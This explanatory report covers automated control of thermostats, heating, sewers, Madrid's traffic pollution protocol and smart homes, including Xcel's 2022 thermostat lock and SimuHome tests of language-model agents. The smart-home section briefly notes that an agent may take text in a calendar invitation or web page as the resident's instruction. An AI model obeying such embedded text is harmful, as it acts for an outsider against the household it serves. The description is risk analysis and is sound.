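Suppose a utility can adjust 30,000 thermostats. On the morning of a hot day, its software uses the weather forecast and a list of available power stations to predict a shortage of 30 megawatts (MW) from 5 to 8 p.m. Each home's air conditioner draws 3 kilowatts (kW) when running and runs 40 percent of the time, so it draws 1.2 kW on average. Stopping all 30,000 would reduce demand by 36 MW.

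At 5 p.m., the server raises every thermostat from 24 to 26 degrees, and the air conditioners stop. After perhaps an hour, the houses reach 26 degrees and the air conditioners start again, using only a little less electricity than before. If it is 35 degrees outside, the difference between outdoors and indoors has fallen from 11 degrees to 9, so about 18 percent less heat flows in, and the reduction in demand shrinks from 36 MW to about 6.5 MW. To cover all three hours, the utility has to call on different groups of homes in turn, or cool the houses earlier in the afternoon so they take longer to warm up.

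Residents can usually override the command by turning the thermostat back down. If 20 percent do so straight away, the initial reduction is 28.8 MW, which is less than the utility needs. The software therefore has to allow for overrides when choosing how many homes to include.

The simplest schemes pay customers a flat amount. The utility Xcel Energy gave Colorado customers a $100 credit for joining its thermostat programme and $25 a year after that, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022). Other schemes pay for each kilowatt-hour saved. Since 2011, some organisations in the US have had to pay for demand response at the market price of energy, according to a brief from the Colorado General Assembly.

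To pay a household by the kilowatt-hour for cutting its use, a utility needs a baseline, an estimate of what the household would have used without the command. If the home used 3.6 kilowatt-hours in the same three hours on similar days and uses 2.6 during the event, the utility pays for one kilowatt-hour. A household that was going out anyway gets paid without changing its plans, while one that already saves energy can earn little because it has little use left to cut. *Load control consumer protection guidance* (2026), from Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, suggests that companies ask customers whether they underheat their homes, because this may affect the baseline and the savings. In Ofgem's illustrative figures, homes that accept a new heating schedule on most days save £18 a month on a £300 bill and £3 on a £50 bill.

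### Planning the heat for one room

A heating system that responds to prices makes a similar trade-off inside one home. Predictive control can express it as a short calculation. For a room with an electric heater, the controller chooses the power for each hour to

minimise the sum over all hours of: price × power + *w* × (temperature − desired temperature)²

subject to

next temperature = temperature + 2 × power − 0.1 × (temperature − outdoor temperature)

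0 ≤ power ≤ 2 kW

17 ≤ temperature ≤ 22 degrees

The first line is the objective, which adds the electricity bill to a penalty for discomfort based on the temperature at the end of each hour. The comfort weight *w* sets the size of the penalty. With a weight of 10, an hour that ends one degree from the desired temperature counts as much as 10 pence on the bill, and an hour that ends two degrees away counts as much as 40. The second line is the heat equation. In this room, one kilowatt adds 2 degrees in an hour, and a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures is lost. The last two lines are constraints.

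The room starts at the desired 20 degrees, and it is freezing outside (0 degrees). It loses 2 degrees an hour, so the heater needs 1 kW to keep it steady. Electricity costs 10 pence per kilowatt-hour in the first hour, 40 in the second and 10 in the third. Keeping the room at exactly 20 degrees would cost 60 pence. These are the best plans for three comfort weights:

| Comfort weight | Power in hours 1, 2 and 3 (kW) | Temperature after each hour | Cost |
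|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.07, 0.86, 1.04 | 20.1, 19.8, 20.0 | 56p |
| 10 | 1.33, 0.32, 1.22 | 20.7, 19.2, 19.8 | 38p |
| 2 | 1.43, 0, 0.93 | 20.9, 18.8, 18.8 | 24p |

With a high weight, the heater runs almost steadily. With a low weight, it warms the room before the expensive hour, then switches off for that hour and lets the temperature fall. The room is still cool at the end of this plan partly because the calculation doesn't count warmth after the third hour. Real controllers reduce this effect by planning further ahead and replanning after each step.

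Whoever sets the comfort weight decides how cold the room may get to save money, and the resident may never see that weight. A temperature limit is easier to understand and can cost very little. In the example with a weight of 2, if the lower limit rises from 17 to 19 degrees, the best plan heats the room to 21.1 degrees in the first hour and still uses no power in the second. The cost rises from about 24 pence to 25.

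Estimates of savings also depend on how far the household lets the home cool. DESNZ calculates that a smart tariff and flexible use would save a home with a heat pump over £250 a year. This assumes that the heat pump, like the heater in the bottom row of the table, doesn't run at all at peak times. Residents of a house that loses heat quickly would notice the drop in temperature.

### What reinforcement learning replaces

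Predictive control needs the two numbers in the heat equation, here 2 and 0.1, which differ from room to room and change when someone opens a window. It also has to solve a new optimisation problem at every step. Reinforcement learning replaces the equation and the repeated optimisation with a trained function that turns temperatures, prices and the time of day into a command. It still needs an objective. The reward can be the same sum of cost and discomfort, negated, so someone still has to choose the comfort weight.

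Training usually also requires a simulator of the building. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), a study of home heating and cooling, trained its two learning methods for 500,000 steps each. If each step lasted 15 minutes, training either one in a real house would take more than 14 years.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments that Luo and colleagues ran in 2022 with the building-management company Trane Technologies on two commercial cooling systems. The trained software chose target values for the existing controllers to follow. If it had no safe action, the old control sequence took over. In live tests, the software used 13 percent less energy than the existing control in a mixed-use building and 9 percent less at a university's cooling plant.

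These savings come from only two sites, and a supplier took part in the work. The survey describes the projects as live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because there is no public primary source and the controller may have used predictive control.

Energy savings are hard to judge without the indoor temperatures, because any controller can reduce a cooling bill by letting the rooms get warmer. In the heating example above, lowering the comfort weight from 50 to 2 cut the cost by more than half without improving the method.

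The baseline matters as much here as it does at junctions. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses as its baseline a rule that lets an empty house cool to 18 degrees in winter and warm to 27 in summer, which is harder to beat than a thermostat with one setting all day. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of control methods, cites an estimate that occupancy-based thermostats can cut energy use by 30 to 50 percent. That range seems optimistic for a home where someone is usually in, but a household with an ordinary thermostat should probably try an occupancy rule before paying for a trained controller.

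### When everything restarts at once

At 8 p.m., the utility has to return the air conditioners to normal. On an ordinary evening, they switch on and off at different times. A fleet of 100,000 air conditioners of 3 kW, each running 40 percent of the time, draws

100,000 × 3 kW × 0.4 = 120 MW

If a command keeps all the air conditioners off for two hours, every house is too warm by the end. The air conditioners then all start together and draw 300 MW, which is 180 MW more than usual. Engineers call this a rebound. Because of it, relieving a shortage at 6 p.m. can cause another at 8 p.m.

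Cheap electricity can have the same effect without any emergency. The UK government's *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, a consultation draft, would require car chargers to come with default charging hours outside peak times, which it defines as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. Many cars plugged in after work could then start charging at exactly 10 p.m., so the draft would also require smart appliances to wait a random time of up to 10 minutes by default. A company that controls them remotely could extend this to 30 minutes, and a resident could cancel the delay each time.

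A short random delay limits how suddenly demand rises, but not necessarily how high it gets. If the 100,000 air conditioners restart at random times over 10 minutes, demand rises by 30 MW a minute, which gives power stations some time to respond. But if each house needs half an hour of continuous cooling, all of them are running after 10 minutes, and demand still reaches 300 MW.

Staggering the release over a longer period reduces the peak itself. If the utility releases the homes evenly over two hours, about 25,000 are catching up at any time once the release is under way, and they draw 75 MW. By the end, the other 75,000 are back to normal and draw 90 MW, so the total peaks at about 165 MW. But the last homes wait two hours longer than the first. The utility could change the order each time, or release homes with frail residents first.

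The automatic delay in the British draft would not apply while a company controls an appliance directly. That makes sense if the grid needs an immediate response, but it leaves the company responsible for staggering the release.

BEAMA, a British trade body for equipment manufacturers, accepts the reason for delaying car chargers but has asked for the delays to be kept to a minimum. It opposes any random delays for home heating, according to the trade publication Heating and Ventilating. A sleeping driver is unlikely to mind a ten-minute wait, but someone who turns up the heating in a cold room may think it is broken if it doesn't start right away. The charity Citizens Advice wants companies to explain clearly how delays and overrides work, and warns about the effects on people who need predictable warmth.

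### Who decides in an emergency?

On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy took control of about 22,000 thermostats in Colorado. Company spokesperson Michelle Aguayo attributed this to high temperatures and an unexpected loss of generation, according to Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022). Customers in the AC Rewards programme could normally override Xcel's settings, but this time they could not, because the terms allowed the company to lock the thermostats in an "energy emergency". It was the first such emergency in the programme's six years.

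Xcel confirmed to the television station Denver7 that the lock lasted for hours. One customer said that his thermostat stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) while it was 90°F (32°C) outside. Others reported on social media that it was as hot as 88°F (31°C) inside their homes. A thermostat locked at 26°C doesn't by itself explain an indoor temperature of 31°C, so those air conditioners may have been too weak for the heat, or Xcel may have locked their thermostats at a higher temperature.

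The argument for a lock is that the alternative may be a blackout. If each of the 22,000 air conditioners had been drawing 1.2 kW, stopping them would have reduced demand by about 26 MW. A utility would have to disconnect more than 10,000 homes using 2.5 kW each to achieve the same reduction. Those residents would lose their lights, refrigerators and medical equipment as well as their cooling, and most would never have joined a programme or received a payment. The lock affected fewer than 2 percent of Xcel's roughly 1.3 million customers in Colorado.

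Overrides also come at the worst time for the utility, because people are most likely to use them on the hottest days. If 30 percent of the 22,000 customers had overridden the command, Xcel would have lost nearly 8 MW of the saving when it was already short of power.

The customers' objection is also reasonable. Xcel stressed that the programme was voluntary, but someone who had overridden the thermostat many times over six years could easily have forgotten that the terms allowed a lock. A resident's health can also change after they sign up. A lock takes the decision away from people in the house, who know if someone has just come home from hospital, and leaves it to a server that has the thermostat's reading but not that information.

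A utility could keep most of the saving without a complete lock. It could set a maximum indoor temperature above which cooling always resumes, limit the lock to an hour per home, and let anyone with a medical need leave the event immediately. It would then have to enrol more homes to get the same reduction. Asking people to use less is gentler still, but the utility can't know in advance how many will respond. The Colorado General Assembly's brief gives the example of an emergency alert that Xcel issued in August 2025, when another heatwave coincided with a power plant outage.

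### British rules for remote control

Britain is creating a licence for companies that control household devices remotely. As of August 2026, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) planned to put the regulations before Parliament that autumn, open applications in March 2027 and make the licence compulsory in March 2028. It will cover private electric cars and their chargers, home batteries and several kinds of electric heating.

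Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026) distinguishes load controllers, which send commands to devices, from flexibility service providers, which have the contract with the customer. One company may be both.

Draft licence conditions published by the UK government in December 2025 include a "load control check". A load controller would have to consider how its commands affect appliances and the electricity system, put controls in place against unintended consequences, and check its data for irregularities. Some companies objected that "unintended or adverse consequences" was too broad and could make them responsible for things they cannot see or influence. DESNZ replied that it expects companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks, not to prevent every bad outcome. A company that released all its heaters at once would have trouble defending itself under that standard,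 because a synchronised rebound is foreseeable.

The draft also requires a load controller to notify the government once it controls 300 MW or more, and to report significant cyber incidents within 72 hours. A group of 100,000 heaters of 3 kW each would reach the 300 MW threshold if counted at full power.

The government plans to exempt companies from licensing if they shift electricity use only for the customer's benefit, without selling a service to grid operators or electricity traders. It is also considering exemptions for small companies, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. That would spare them much paperwork, but many small companies responding to the same price could still cause a rebound together. Applicants will receive a licence automatically if Ofgem has not processed their application within nine months. This keeps existing services running, but a company could control thousands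 of heaters before the regulator has finished checking it.

Companies that contract with customers must take reasonable steps before sign-up to identify risks and make sure the service is suitable, especially if it affects heating. Ofgem's guidance suggests asking whether the home holds its heat and whether anyone living there has a medical condition that a disruption could affect. Companies must also help customers who need different settings when their circumstances change. Customers must be able to leave easily, and an exit fee may not exceed the company's direct loss.

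The guidance is weaker on overrides. Companies "should" offer one and make sure that customers can rely on it if remote control goes wrong. Ofgem uses "should" for behaviour it strongly encourages, and reserves "must" for mandatory behaviour.

The draft appliance regulations are stricter. Manufacturers would have to build chargers, heating appliances and home batteries so that the user can override remote control. Appliances would also have to reject any command that would endanger people or property, and keep heating or charging if they lost their internet connection. These rules would apply to new heating appliances and batteries from 31 December 2027.

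Such rules would make it difficult to impose a lock like Colorado's on a new heat pump that feeds radiators. They would not prevent one on most air conditioners, because the draft excludes heat pumps that directly heat or cool the air in a room.

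## How do cities control water and air pollution automatically?

A city can hold rainwater in tanks and half-empty pipes until its treatment plant has room, and software can run the gates and pumps without anyone approving each movement. Cities cannot store polluted air, so they have to reduce the traffic that produces it. In Madrid, sensors and forecasts start the process of restricting traffic, but a city councillor signs the order that keeps cars off the road.

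### Holding water back or releasing it

Many older cities have combined sewers, which carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipes. In heavy rain, more water can arrive than the treatment plant can take, and the excess flows untreated into a river. This is called a combined sewer overflow. A controller can reduce overflows by using level sensors to find spare room in the network and adjusting gates and pumps to send water there. With a rain forecast, it can also make room before the rain arrives.

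Suppose a tank that holds up to 1,000 cubic metres contains 600, and the forecast gives a 30 percent chance of a storm that would add 700. If the controller keeps the water and the storm comes, 300 cubic metres will overflow. If it releases 300 now, the storm will fill the tank exactly.

cost of releasing now = 300 × cost of an early release per cubic metre

expected cost of holding = 0.3 × 300 × cost of an overflow per cubic metre

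If the storm has a 30 percent chance of arriving, an early release is worthwhile when an overflow would do more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, times as much harm per cubic metre as the release. If the chance is 10 percent, the overflow would have to do more than 10 times as much harm.

The downside of an early release depends on the rest of the network. If the treatment plant has room, there is almost none, because the plant would have to treat the water later anyway. If the plant is full, the released water may end up in the river and do as much harm as an overflow that might never have happened, so the controller should hold it. The controller therefore needs readings from downstream as well as from the tank.

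Real forecasts also give a range of amounts. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of 500 cubic metres and a 10 percent chance of 700. Releasing the first 100 cubic metres reduces overflow in either storm, but releasing another 200 helps only in the larger one. If overflow is five times as bad as early release of the same volume, releasing 100 is best. Under predictive control, the software would repeat this calculation with every new forecast.

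Real-time control also works for rainwater that never enters a combined sewer. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Smart Data Infrastructure for Wet Weather Control and Decision Support* (2018) includes a case from Philadelphia in which it is used to manage the discharge from a retention pond.

### South Bend's sewers

South Bend, Indiana, has one of the best-known systems of this kind. The city installed its first networked sensors in 2008 and began adding automated valves in 2010. By 2021, it had about 160 sensors, including seven rain gauges, according to Landers (2021), writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers. A computer model of the sewers uses rain measurements and forecasts to simulate what might happen next, and an optimisation program uses live sensor data to set the valves. Storms rarely hit every neighbourhood equally hard, so the valves can hold water back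 where the rain is lighter and let it flow freely where it is heavier (AP, 2012).

The system has 13 automated gates and valves, which operators can monitor on control-room screens, phones and tablets and override at any time, according to a supplier's press release on 3BL Media. Nobody has to approve each valve movement.

In 2008, the sewers discharged as much as 2 billion gallons (7.6 million cubic metres) into the St. Joseph River. Luis Montestruque, who founded the company that developed the system, told Landers that overflows had since fallen by more than 70 percent. EPA reports the same percentage, which it says is roughly 1 billion gallons a year. Xylem, which bought Montestruque's company in 2018, also reports a reduction of roughly 1 billion gallons but puts it at more than 80 percent.

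These figures do not fit together well, since one billion gallons is only half of 2 billion. If it represents 70 percent of the starting level, that level was about 1.4 billion gallons a year and about 0.4 billion remained; at 80 percent, the starting level was 1.25 billion. The 2 billion may have come from an unusually wet year, but Landers gives neither yearly volumes nor rainfall. EPA's description closely resembles Xylem's, so it is probably not based on a separate measurement.

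In the same years, the city made other changes that can also reduce overflows. After a 2012 agreement with the federal government, it spent about $150 million on upgrades to the treatment plant, separate pipes for sewage and rainwater, and the control system. In an earlier City of South Bend document, the public works director expected the $6 million control system to improve the sewers' performance by 25 percent. Performance is not the same measure as overflow volume, but that estimate is another reason to doubt that the software produced the whole reduction. Overflows clearly fell, but the published figures don't show how much of the fall came from automatic control.

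The sensors alone seem to have helped. According to a City of South Bend record, dry-weather overflows fell by 66 percent in 2009, the first full year of monitoring, before the city began adding automated valves. Blockages often cause such overflows, and a rising water level can show a crew where to look.

Better data also changed what the city plans to build. Eric Horvath, its director of public works, told Landers that the 2012 plan relied on inaccurate data and would have made some structures too large and others too small. The revised plan costs $276 million, compared with the $713 million left to spend under the old one. It still includes more than 12 million gallons of new storage and a larger treatment plant, because software can't add capacity to the system.

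### Faulty readings and extreme storms

A level sensor's readings can drift gradually away from the true value. If the sensor in the example reads 100 cubic metres too low, the controller registers 500 instead of 600 and releases only 200. The storm then brings the total to 1,100, and 100 cubic metres overflow. If the sensor reads 300 too low, the controller releases nothing and 300 cubic metres overflow, as they would without any control. A sensor that reads too high causes unnecessary releases, which do little harm if the treatment plant has room.

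A constant sensor error is hard to notice during normal operation, because the reading still rises and falls by the right amount. Engineers can check for one when they know the tank is empty, since the sensor should then read zero. They can also compare its readings with those of a second sensor, preferably of a different type.

In a storm beyond the design range, the tank can overflow even if the controller has emptied it completely. If 1,500 cubic metres arrive, emptying the tank beforehand reduces the overflow from 1,100 cubic metres to 500, but only if the forecast comes early enough and the pipes downstream can take the water. In South Bend, the valves work best when some districts get less rain than others. An extreme storm over the whole city fills every pipe, so there is nowhere to divert the water.

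Closing a gate to hold water back raises the level upstream and may push sewage into basements. A simple constraint would open the gate when the water reaches a set level, whatever the optimisation program recommends. This safeguard is especially important because South Bend's system uses machine learning to predict how the sewers will respond to weather, and such predictions are least reliable for storms larger than any in the training data.

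### Madrid's protocol for nitrogen dioxide

Nitrogen dioxide is a gas that irritates the lungs, and in Madrid it comes mainly from traffic. Madrid City Council's *Protocolo de actuación para episodios de contaminación por dióxido de nitrógeno*, published in December 2018, sets three levels in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³):

- Prewarning: two stations in the same zone exceed 180 µg/m³ for two consecutive hours, or any three in the city do so for three hours.
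- Warning: the same rule applies at 200 µg/m³.
- Alert: three stations in the same zone exceed 400 µg/m³ for three consecutive hours. In the northwestern zone, which has only two stations, both must do so.

If the weather forecast is also unfavourable, these levels lead to increasingly strict measures. The M-30 is a ring road around the centre.

| Scenario | Trigger | Main traffic restrictions |
|---|---|---|
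| 1 | Prewarning on 1 day | Speed limit of 70 km/h on the M-30 and its approach roads |
| 2 | Prewarning on 2 days in a row, or warning on 1 | In addition, parking limits and a ban on vehicles without an environmental label on and inside the M-30 |
| 3 | Prewarning on 3 days in a row, or warning on 2 | The ban on unlabelled vehicles covers the whole city |
| 4 | Warning on 4 days in a row | In addition, a ban on vehicles with a B label, the lowest class, on and inside the M-30 |
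| Alert | Alert on 1 day | Only zero-emission and "ECO" vehicles may drive in the city |

The driving bans apply from 6:30 a.m. to 10 p.m., with exceptions for emergency services, public transport and several other groups.

Measurement and forecasting are automatic, but imposing restrictions is not. The councillor responsible for air quality has to approve a decree for parking and driving bans. A group of officials from the city, the police, transport operators and the weather agency coordinates the measures. It can propose delaying a ban that might backfire, for example by causing congestion when people leave for a holiday.

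The city must announce a driving ban by noon on the day before, which gives people time to plan but slows the response. On a Monday in January 2021, readings at the Villaverde and Plaza Elíptica stations exceeded the prewarning level at 8 and 9 p.m., according to Gacetín Madrid (2021). The city reduced the speed limit on Tuesday and lifted the restriction at midnight because rain and strong wind were forecast. If the readings had been high enough for a driving ban, the city could not have started one before Wednesday morning, when the air was expected to improve.

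A good forecast can shorten this delay, because the protocol also counts levels the city's model predicts. *SOCAIRE* (2020) describes a forecasting system intended to help Madrid anticipate when these conditions will arise.

### Effects on air and traffic

The restrictions were first seriously tested in December 2016, under an earlier version of the protocol. Its first stage lowered the speed limit, the second restricted parking, and the third banned about half of conventional private cars from the centre, based on their number plates. In *Application of a short term air quality action plan in Madrid (Spain)*, Borge, Artíñano and colleagues (2018) found from air measurements that only the third stage significantly affected peak concentrations. That stage may have prevented a further rise of up to 15 percent in the centre. On the outskirts, pollution stayed the same or rose slightly.

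Nobody could measure what the air would have been like without the restrictions, so researchers also simulated it. *Multi-scale modeling of a short term NO2 action plan in Madrid (Spain)* (Borge, Santiago and colleagues, 2018) found that the third stage cut the daily peak by up to 24 µg/m³, or 14 percent, but had a relevant effect only inside the M-30. It attributed a slight increase on the outskirts to traffic using other routes. *Effects of traffic emission reduction on urban air quality episode using WRF/Chem* (San José, Pérez and colleagues, 2018) simulated the restrictions of 28 and 29 December and concluded that they did not substantially improve the city's air. The results may differ partly because a clear improvement on some central streets has little effect on the city as a whole.

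A thesis by Romero García found that milder measures, such as lower speed limits and parking restrictions, significantly affected how people travelled into Madrid from the east. But apparently too few left their cars at home to make much difference to air quality.

The 2018 protocol replaced the number-plate rule with environmental labels. Vehicles without a label (petrol cars from before 2000 and diesels from before 2006) made 13.41 percent of trips in the central area, according to the trade publication Construible (2018). Banning them there would affect 4.3 percent of the city's traffic emissions. Scenario 2's driving ban could therefore have had only a small effect citywide, even if every driver had obeyed.

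Evidence on displaced traffic is more encouraging from Madrid Central, a permanent low-emission zone. IESE Insight, published by a Spanish business school, reports that nitrogen dioxide fell by 18.6 percent after corrections for weather and holidays, and congestion inside the zone by 16 percent. The pollution did not move to surrounding areas. Salas, Perez-Villadoniga and colleagues, in *Were traffic restrictions in Madrid effective at reducing NO2 levels?*, also found a reduction inside the zone and a smaller one at nearby stations. But these results may not apply to emergency bans, because a permanent rule gives people time to buy a different car or change their commute, while many people given a day's notice can only take another route.

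In 2024, Madrid went a third year in a row without activating its nitrogen dioxide protocol, according to MiraCorredor's *La capital cerró 2024 con los registros de dióxido de nitrógeno*. In 2025, no station reached the hourly limit of 200 µg/m³, according to Madrid City Council's *Calidad del aire 2025*. The city activated its separate ozone protocol 11 times that year.

### Which districts do the sensors protect?

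The rule that two stations must agree prevents one faulty instrument from triggering restrictions. It also means that a single badly polluted street cannot trigger them, and that a zone with more stations has more ways to meet the rule:

| Zone | Stations in the 2018 protocol | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the M-30 | 10 | 45 |
| Southeast | 3 | 3 |
| Northeast | 6 | 15 |
| Northwest | 2 | 1 |
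| Southwest | 3 | 3 |

In the northwest zone, the only two stations are El Pardo and Casa de Campo, both of which the protocol classifies as suburban. Someone living beside a busy road there could breathe air with pollution above the limit while both stations record much lower levels. Restrictions would then depend on readings from other parts of the city.

In February and March 2025, the city put up 118 simple samplers to measure nitrogen dioxide away from its permanent stations. Average concentrations ranged from 9.5 to 49.1 µg/m³, and the highest were in the centre, southwest and southeast. The southwest and southeast each have three stations under the protocol, half as many as the northeast. The samplers measured four-week averages, so they can show where a new station might be useful but cannot trigger an hourly alarm.

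The restrictions also do not always apply where the sensors detect the pollution. Villaverde and Plaza Elíptica, which triggered the speed limit in January 2021, are in the southwestern zone, outside the M-30. If the episode had reached scenario 2, the driving ban would have covered only the M-30 and the area inside it, since a citywide ban begins with scenario 3. Villaverde's residents might have benefited from fewer cars heading for the centre, but they could also have had more traffic from drivers avoiding it.

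A missing or inaccurate station matters most in zones with few stations. Metro construction has kept one northeastern station out of service since 1 September 2025, but that zone still has five others. The northwest has only two, so if either failed, the two-station rule could not be met there. Drift can have a similar effect, because an instrument that reads 5 percent too low shows 176 µg/m³, below the prewarning level, when the true value of 185 is above it.

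Madrid has 24 fixed stations measuring nitrogen dioxide, although the law requires only seven, according to Madrid City Council's *Carta de Servicios de Calidad del Aire 2026*. With only seven, at most three of the five zones could have the two stations that the rule requires.

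## How does a smart home decide, and does it notice danger?

Most household automations are trigger-action rules that a resident wrote or installed. Each rule is easy to check by itself, but several rules may control the same lock or heater and undo each other's actions. Language-model agents can turn a vague request into commands without any rule. In tests, they carry out clear commands fairly well, but they are worse at scheduling future actions and often miss signs that something in the home is wrong.

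### Two sensible rules and a locked door

Suppose a household has two rules for its front door:

- If a detector reports smoke, unlock the door.
- If the door has been unlocked for one minute at night, lock it.

The smoke rule helps people escape and firefighters enter. The night rule protects a household that forgets to lock up. A kitchen fire at night could trigger both rules.

| Time | Event |
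|---|---|
| 2:00:00 | The detector reports smoke |
| 2:00:01 | The smoke rule unlocks the door, which starts the night rule's timer |
| 2:01:01 | The timer runs out and the night rule locks the door |
| After 2:01:01 | The detector still reports smoke, but the door stays locked |

The smoke rule doesn't run again because its trigger is the change from no smoke to smoke, and that change has already happened. People inside can still get out if the lock has a knob they can turn by hand, but a neighbour who comes to help finds the door locked.

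*Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) calls this pattern "self disabling", because the first rule sets off a second one that cancels it. In the paper's example, one rule turns on the air conditioner, the electricity meter reading rises past a limit, and another rule turns the air conditioner off.

The household could change the night rule to lock the door only if no detector senses smoke. Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015), in *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, propose a more general remedy, in which each function has a priority and the system resolves conflicts while it is running. Fire safety would then outrank night locking, but its priority would have to last as long as the smoke. If it applied only at the moment of the unlock command, a lock command a minute later would still lock the door. If someone burns toast, either remedy leaves the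 door unlocked until the detector clears, which seems an acceptable drawback.

### Rules that interact through the room

Rules can also interfere when they control different devices. *TAPInspector* (Yu and Liu, 2021) gives an example with three rules. A heater turns on below 10 degrees, a window opens above 20, and the heater turns off above 26. On a cold day, the heater warms the room past 20 degrees and the window opens. Cold air then keeps the room from reaching 26, so the heater never turns off.

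This fault occurs only because a room takes time to warm up. A check that ignored time would miss the fault, because it would treat the window rule and the switch-off rule as running at the same time.

Delays can also put commands in the wrong order. In another of Yu and Liu's examples, someone comes home and leaves again within ten minutes, and a delayed command then switches on a curling iron in the empty house. Some delays come from the service that runs the rules. IFTTT, a web service that links devices and online accounts, typically checks for new events every one to two minutes but can take up to 15 minutes. If the smoke rule ran through such a service, the door might not unlock until the fire had spread.

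A problematic combination of rules can be hard to spot even when the rules are written out. *SHACR* (2026) describes an apartment with a cleaning schedule, a presence monitor and a rule that unlocks the front door when someone is present. Together they unlock the door during the day, presumably because the presence monitor registers the cleaning robot as a person.

### How often do real rules conflict?

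Nobody has good figures on how often rules interfere in real homes, because the rules people install are private. Wang, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, collected 315,393 published IFTTT rules and assembled imaginary households from them, each with 2 to 60 rules, choosing popular rules more often. In 66 percent of these households, at least two rules could interfere with each other.

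That figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the most common problem was duplication, in which two rules do the same thing, such as sending the same notification. Wang and colleagues also assumed that one rule would trigger another whenever it could, and could not see conditions that might have prevented this. In a separate test, they treated all the rules one person had published as belonging to a single household. About one in five people with at least 10 rules had a problem other than duplication.

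Some of these problems were more than a nuisance. One rule disconnected a home controller from Wi-Fi as soon as the controller was switched on, which made it useless. Another home had an alarm that was supposed to arm itself at 10 a.m. and stay armed until the owner's phone joined the home Wi-Fi. A second rule turned the Wi-Fi off at 9:55, so the alarm armed itself even when the owner was at home.

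Yu and Liu used model checking, which searches the sequences of states a system can reach, and found 533 violations in 1,108 apps from IFTTT and Samsung's SmartThings. One household installs only a few of these apps, and many of the combinations may never occur, so the result does not mean that half of all apps are faulty.

Counting conflicts also requires knowing what the resident wanted. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) lists a conflict between a rule that turns a light on when a sensor detects motion and one that turns it off when motion has lasted over a minute. Together they could annoy someone who is still in the room, but Yu and Liu point out that people deliberately use similar pairs as a timer to turn a light off after a minute.

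Residents often cannot predict what their rules will do. When asked to work out from a list of rules whether a smart lock is open, they may get it wrong, and when in doubt they tend to expect it to stay locked. Woźniak, Walczak and colleagues write in *Connecting the dots* that users often cannot see how their smart homes work, which limits their ability to fix problems. A household could therefore go years without noticing that the smoke and night rules conflict, because ordinary evenings never trigger both.

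### From "make it comfortable" to commands

A language-model agent doesn't need a separate rule for each case. Suppose a resident says "make it comfortable in here" when the living room is at 29 degrees and the air conditioner is off.

1. The agent requests a list of the room's devices and their current readings.
2. It infers a goal. The resident gave no temperature, so the model picks one, perhaps 25 degrees.
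3. It turns on the air conditioner and then sets the temperature. The order matters because some devices reject a new setting while they are off.
4. It checks the temperature again later, since the room takes several minutes to cool.

The model can misread the request in the second step. The resident may have a fever and want the room warmer, or may only want the lights dimmed. Choosing 25 degrees also means trading off comfort against energy use. Predictive control sets this trade-off with a comfort weight that people can inspect or change, but the model provides no such number.

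The agent can also misread the state of the devices. If a heater is still running on an old schedule and the agent turns on the air conditioner without checking, the two will work against each other. The agent can get the timing wrong too. If the resident wants the room cool by 6 p.m. and cooling takes 40 minutes, a command scheduled for 6 p.m. comes too late.

The agent can also mistake outside text, such as a calendar invitation or a web page, for an instruction from the resident.

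### SimuHome: acting now and acting later

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models in a simulated home. The simulator follows Matter, an industry standard for how household devices communicate, and updates temperature, humidity, light and air quality every tenth of a second. It can also run faster than real time, so researchers can immediately check a command scheduled for the evening.

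The test has 600 episodes, divided equally among six types of request. Half of the requests in each type are impossible, for example because the device doesn't exist, and the agent has to explain why. These are the success rates of three models on the requests that were possible:

| Request | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a reading | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Respond to a hint, such as "it feels sticky" | 44% | 60% | 80% |
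| Set a named device | 84% | 76% | 86% |
| Act at a given time | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| Act when another device finishes | 46% | 60% | 72% |
| Coordinate two running devices | 34% | 46% | 56% |

Each figure is based on only 50 episodes, so a score of 60 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 74 percent. Small differences between models could be due to chance, but all three score clearly lower on scheduling than on setting a named device.

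The missing feedback on scheduled commands explains part of the difference. When an agent sends an invalid command to a device, it gets an error message and can try again, as happened in over 40 percent of the successful episodes with a named device. When an agent schedules a command, the simulator confirms only that the command is on the schedule. If the command fails hours later, the agent gets no message.

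Seo and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to review its own schedule before and after it ran. This fixed at most 18.5 percent of the failures when one action depended on another device finishing, and none when two devices had to be coordinated. When the system immediately reported failed commands to the agent, it recovered in 55 to 67 percent of cases. A real home often can't report a failure in time. If someone asks for a heater to switch off after they fall asleep and the command fails, the heater may run into the night with nobody awake to notice.

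GPT-4.1 scored low on hints, but it usually seems to have identified the resident's goal, since only 11 percent of its errors on these requests were wrong guesses about the goal, while 71 percent were wrong devices, wrong commands or skipped steps. It also set some lights to change brightness over two or three seconds, although its instructions called for immediate changes. The simulator checked the lights immediately and counted these gradual changes as failures. When the simulator waited three more seconds, GPT-4.1's score rose from 44 to 62 percent.

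In another respect, the test is lenient. When a hint is about temperature, the simulator checks only whether the temperature moves in the right direction. An agent that set the air conditioner far too cold would pass, so the score doesn't show whether the resident would be comfortable.

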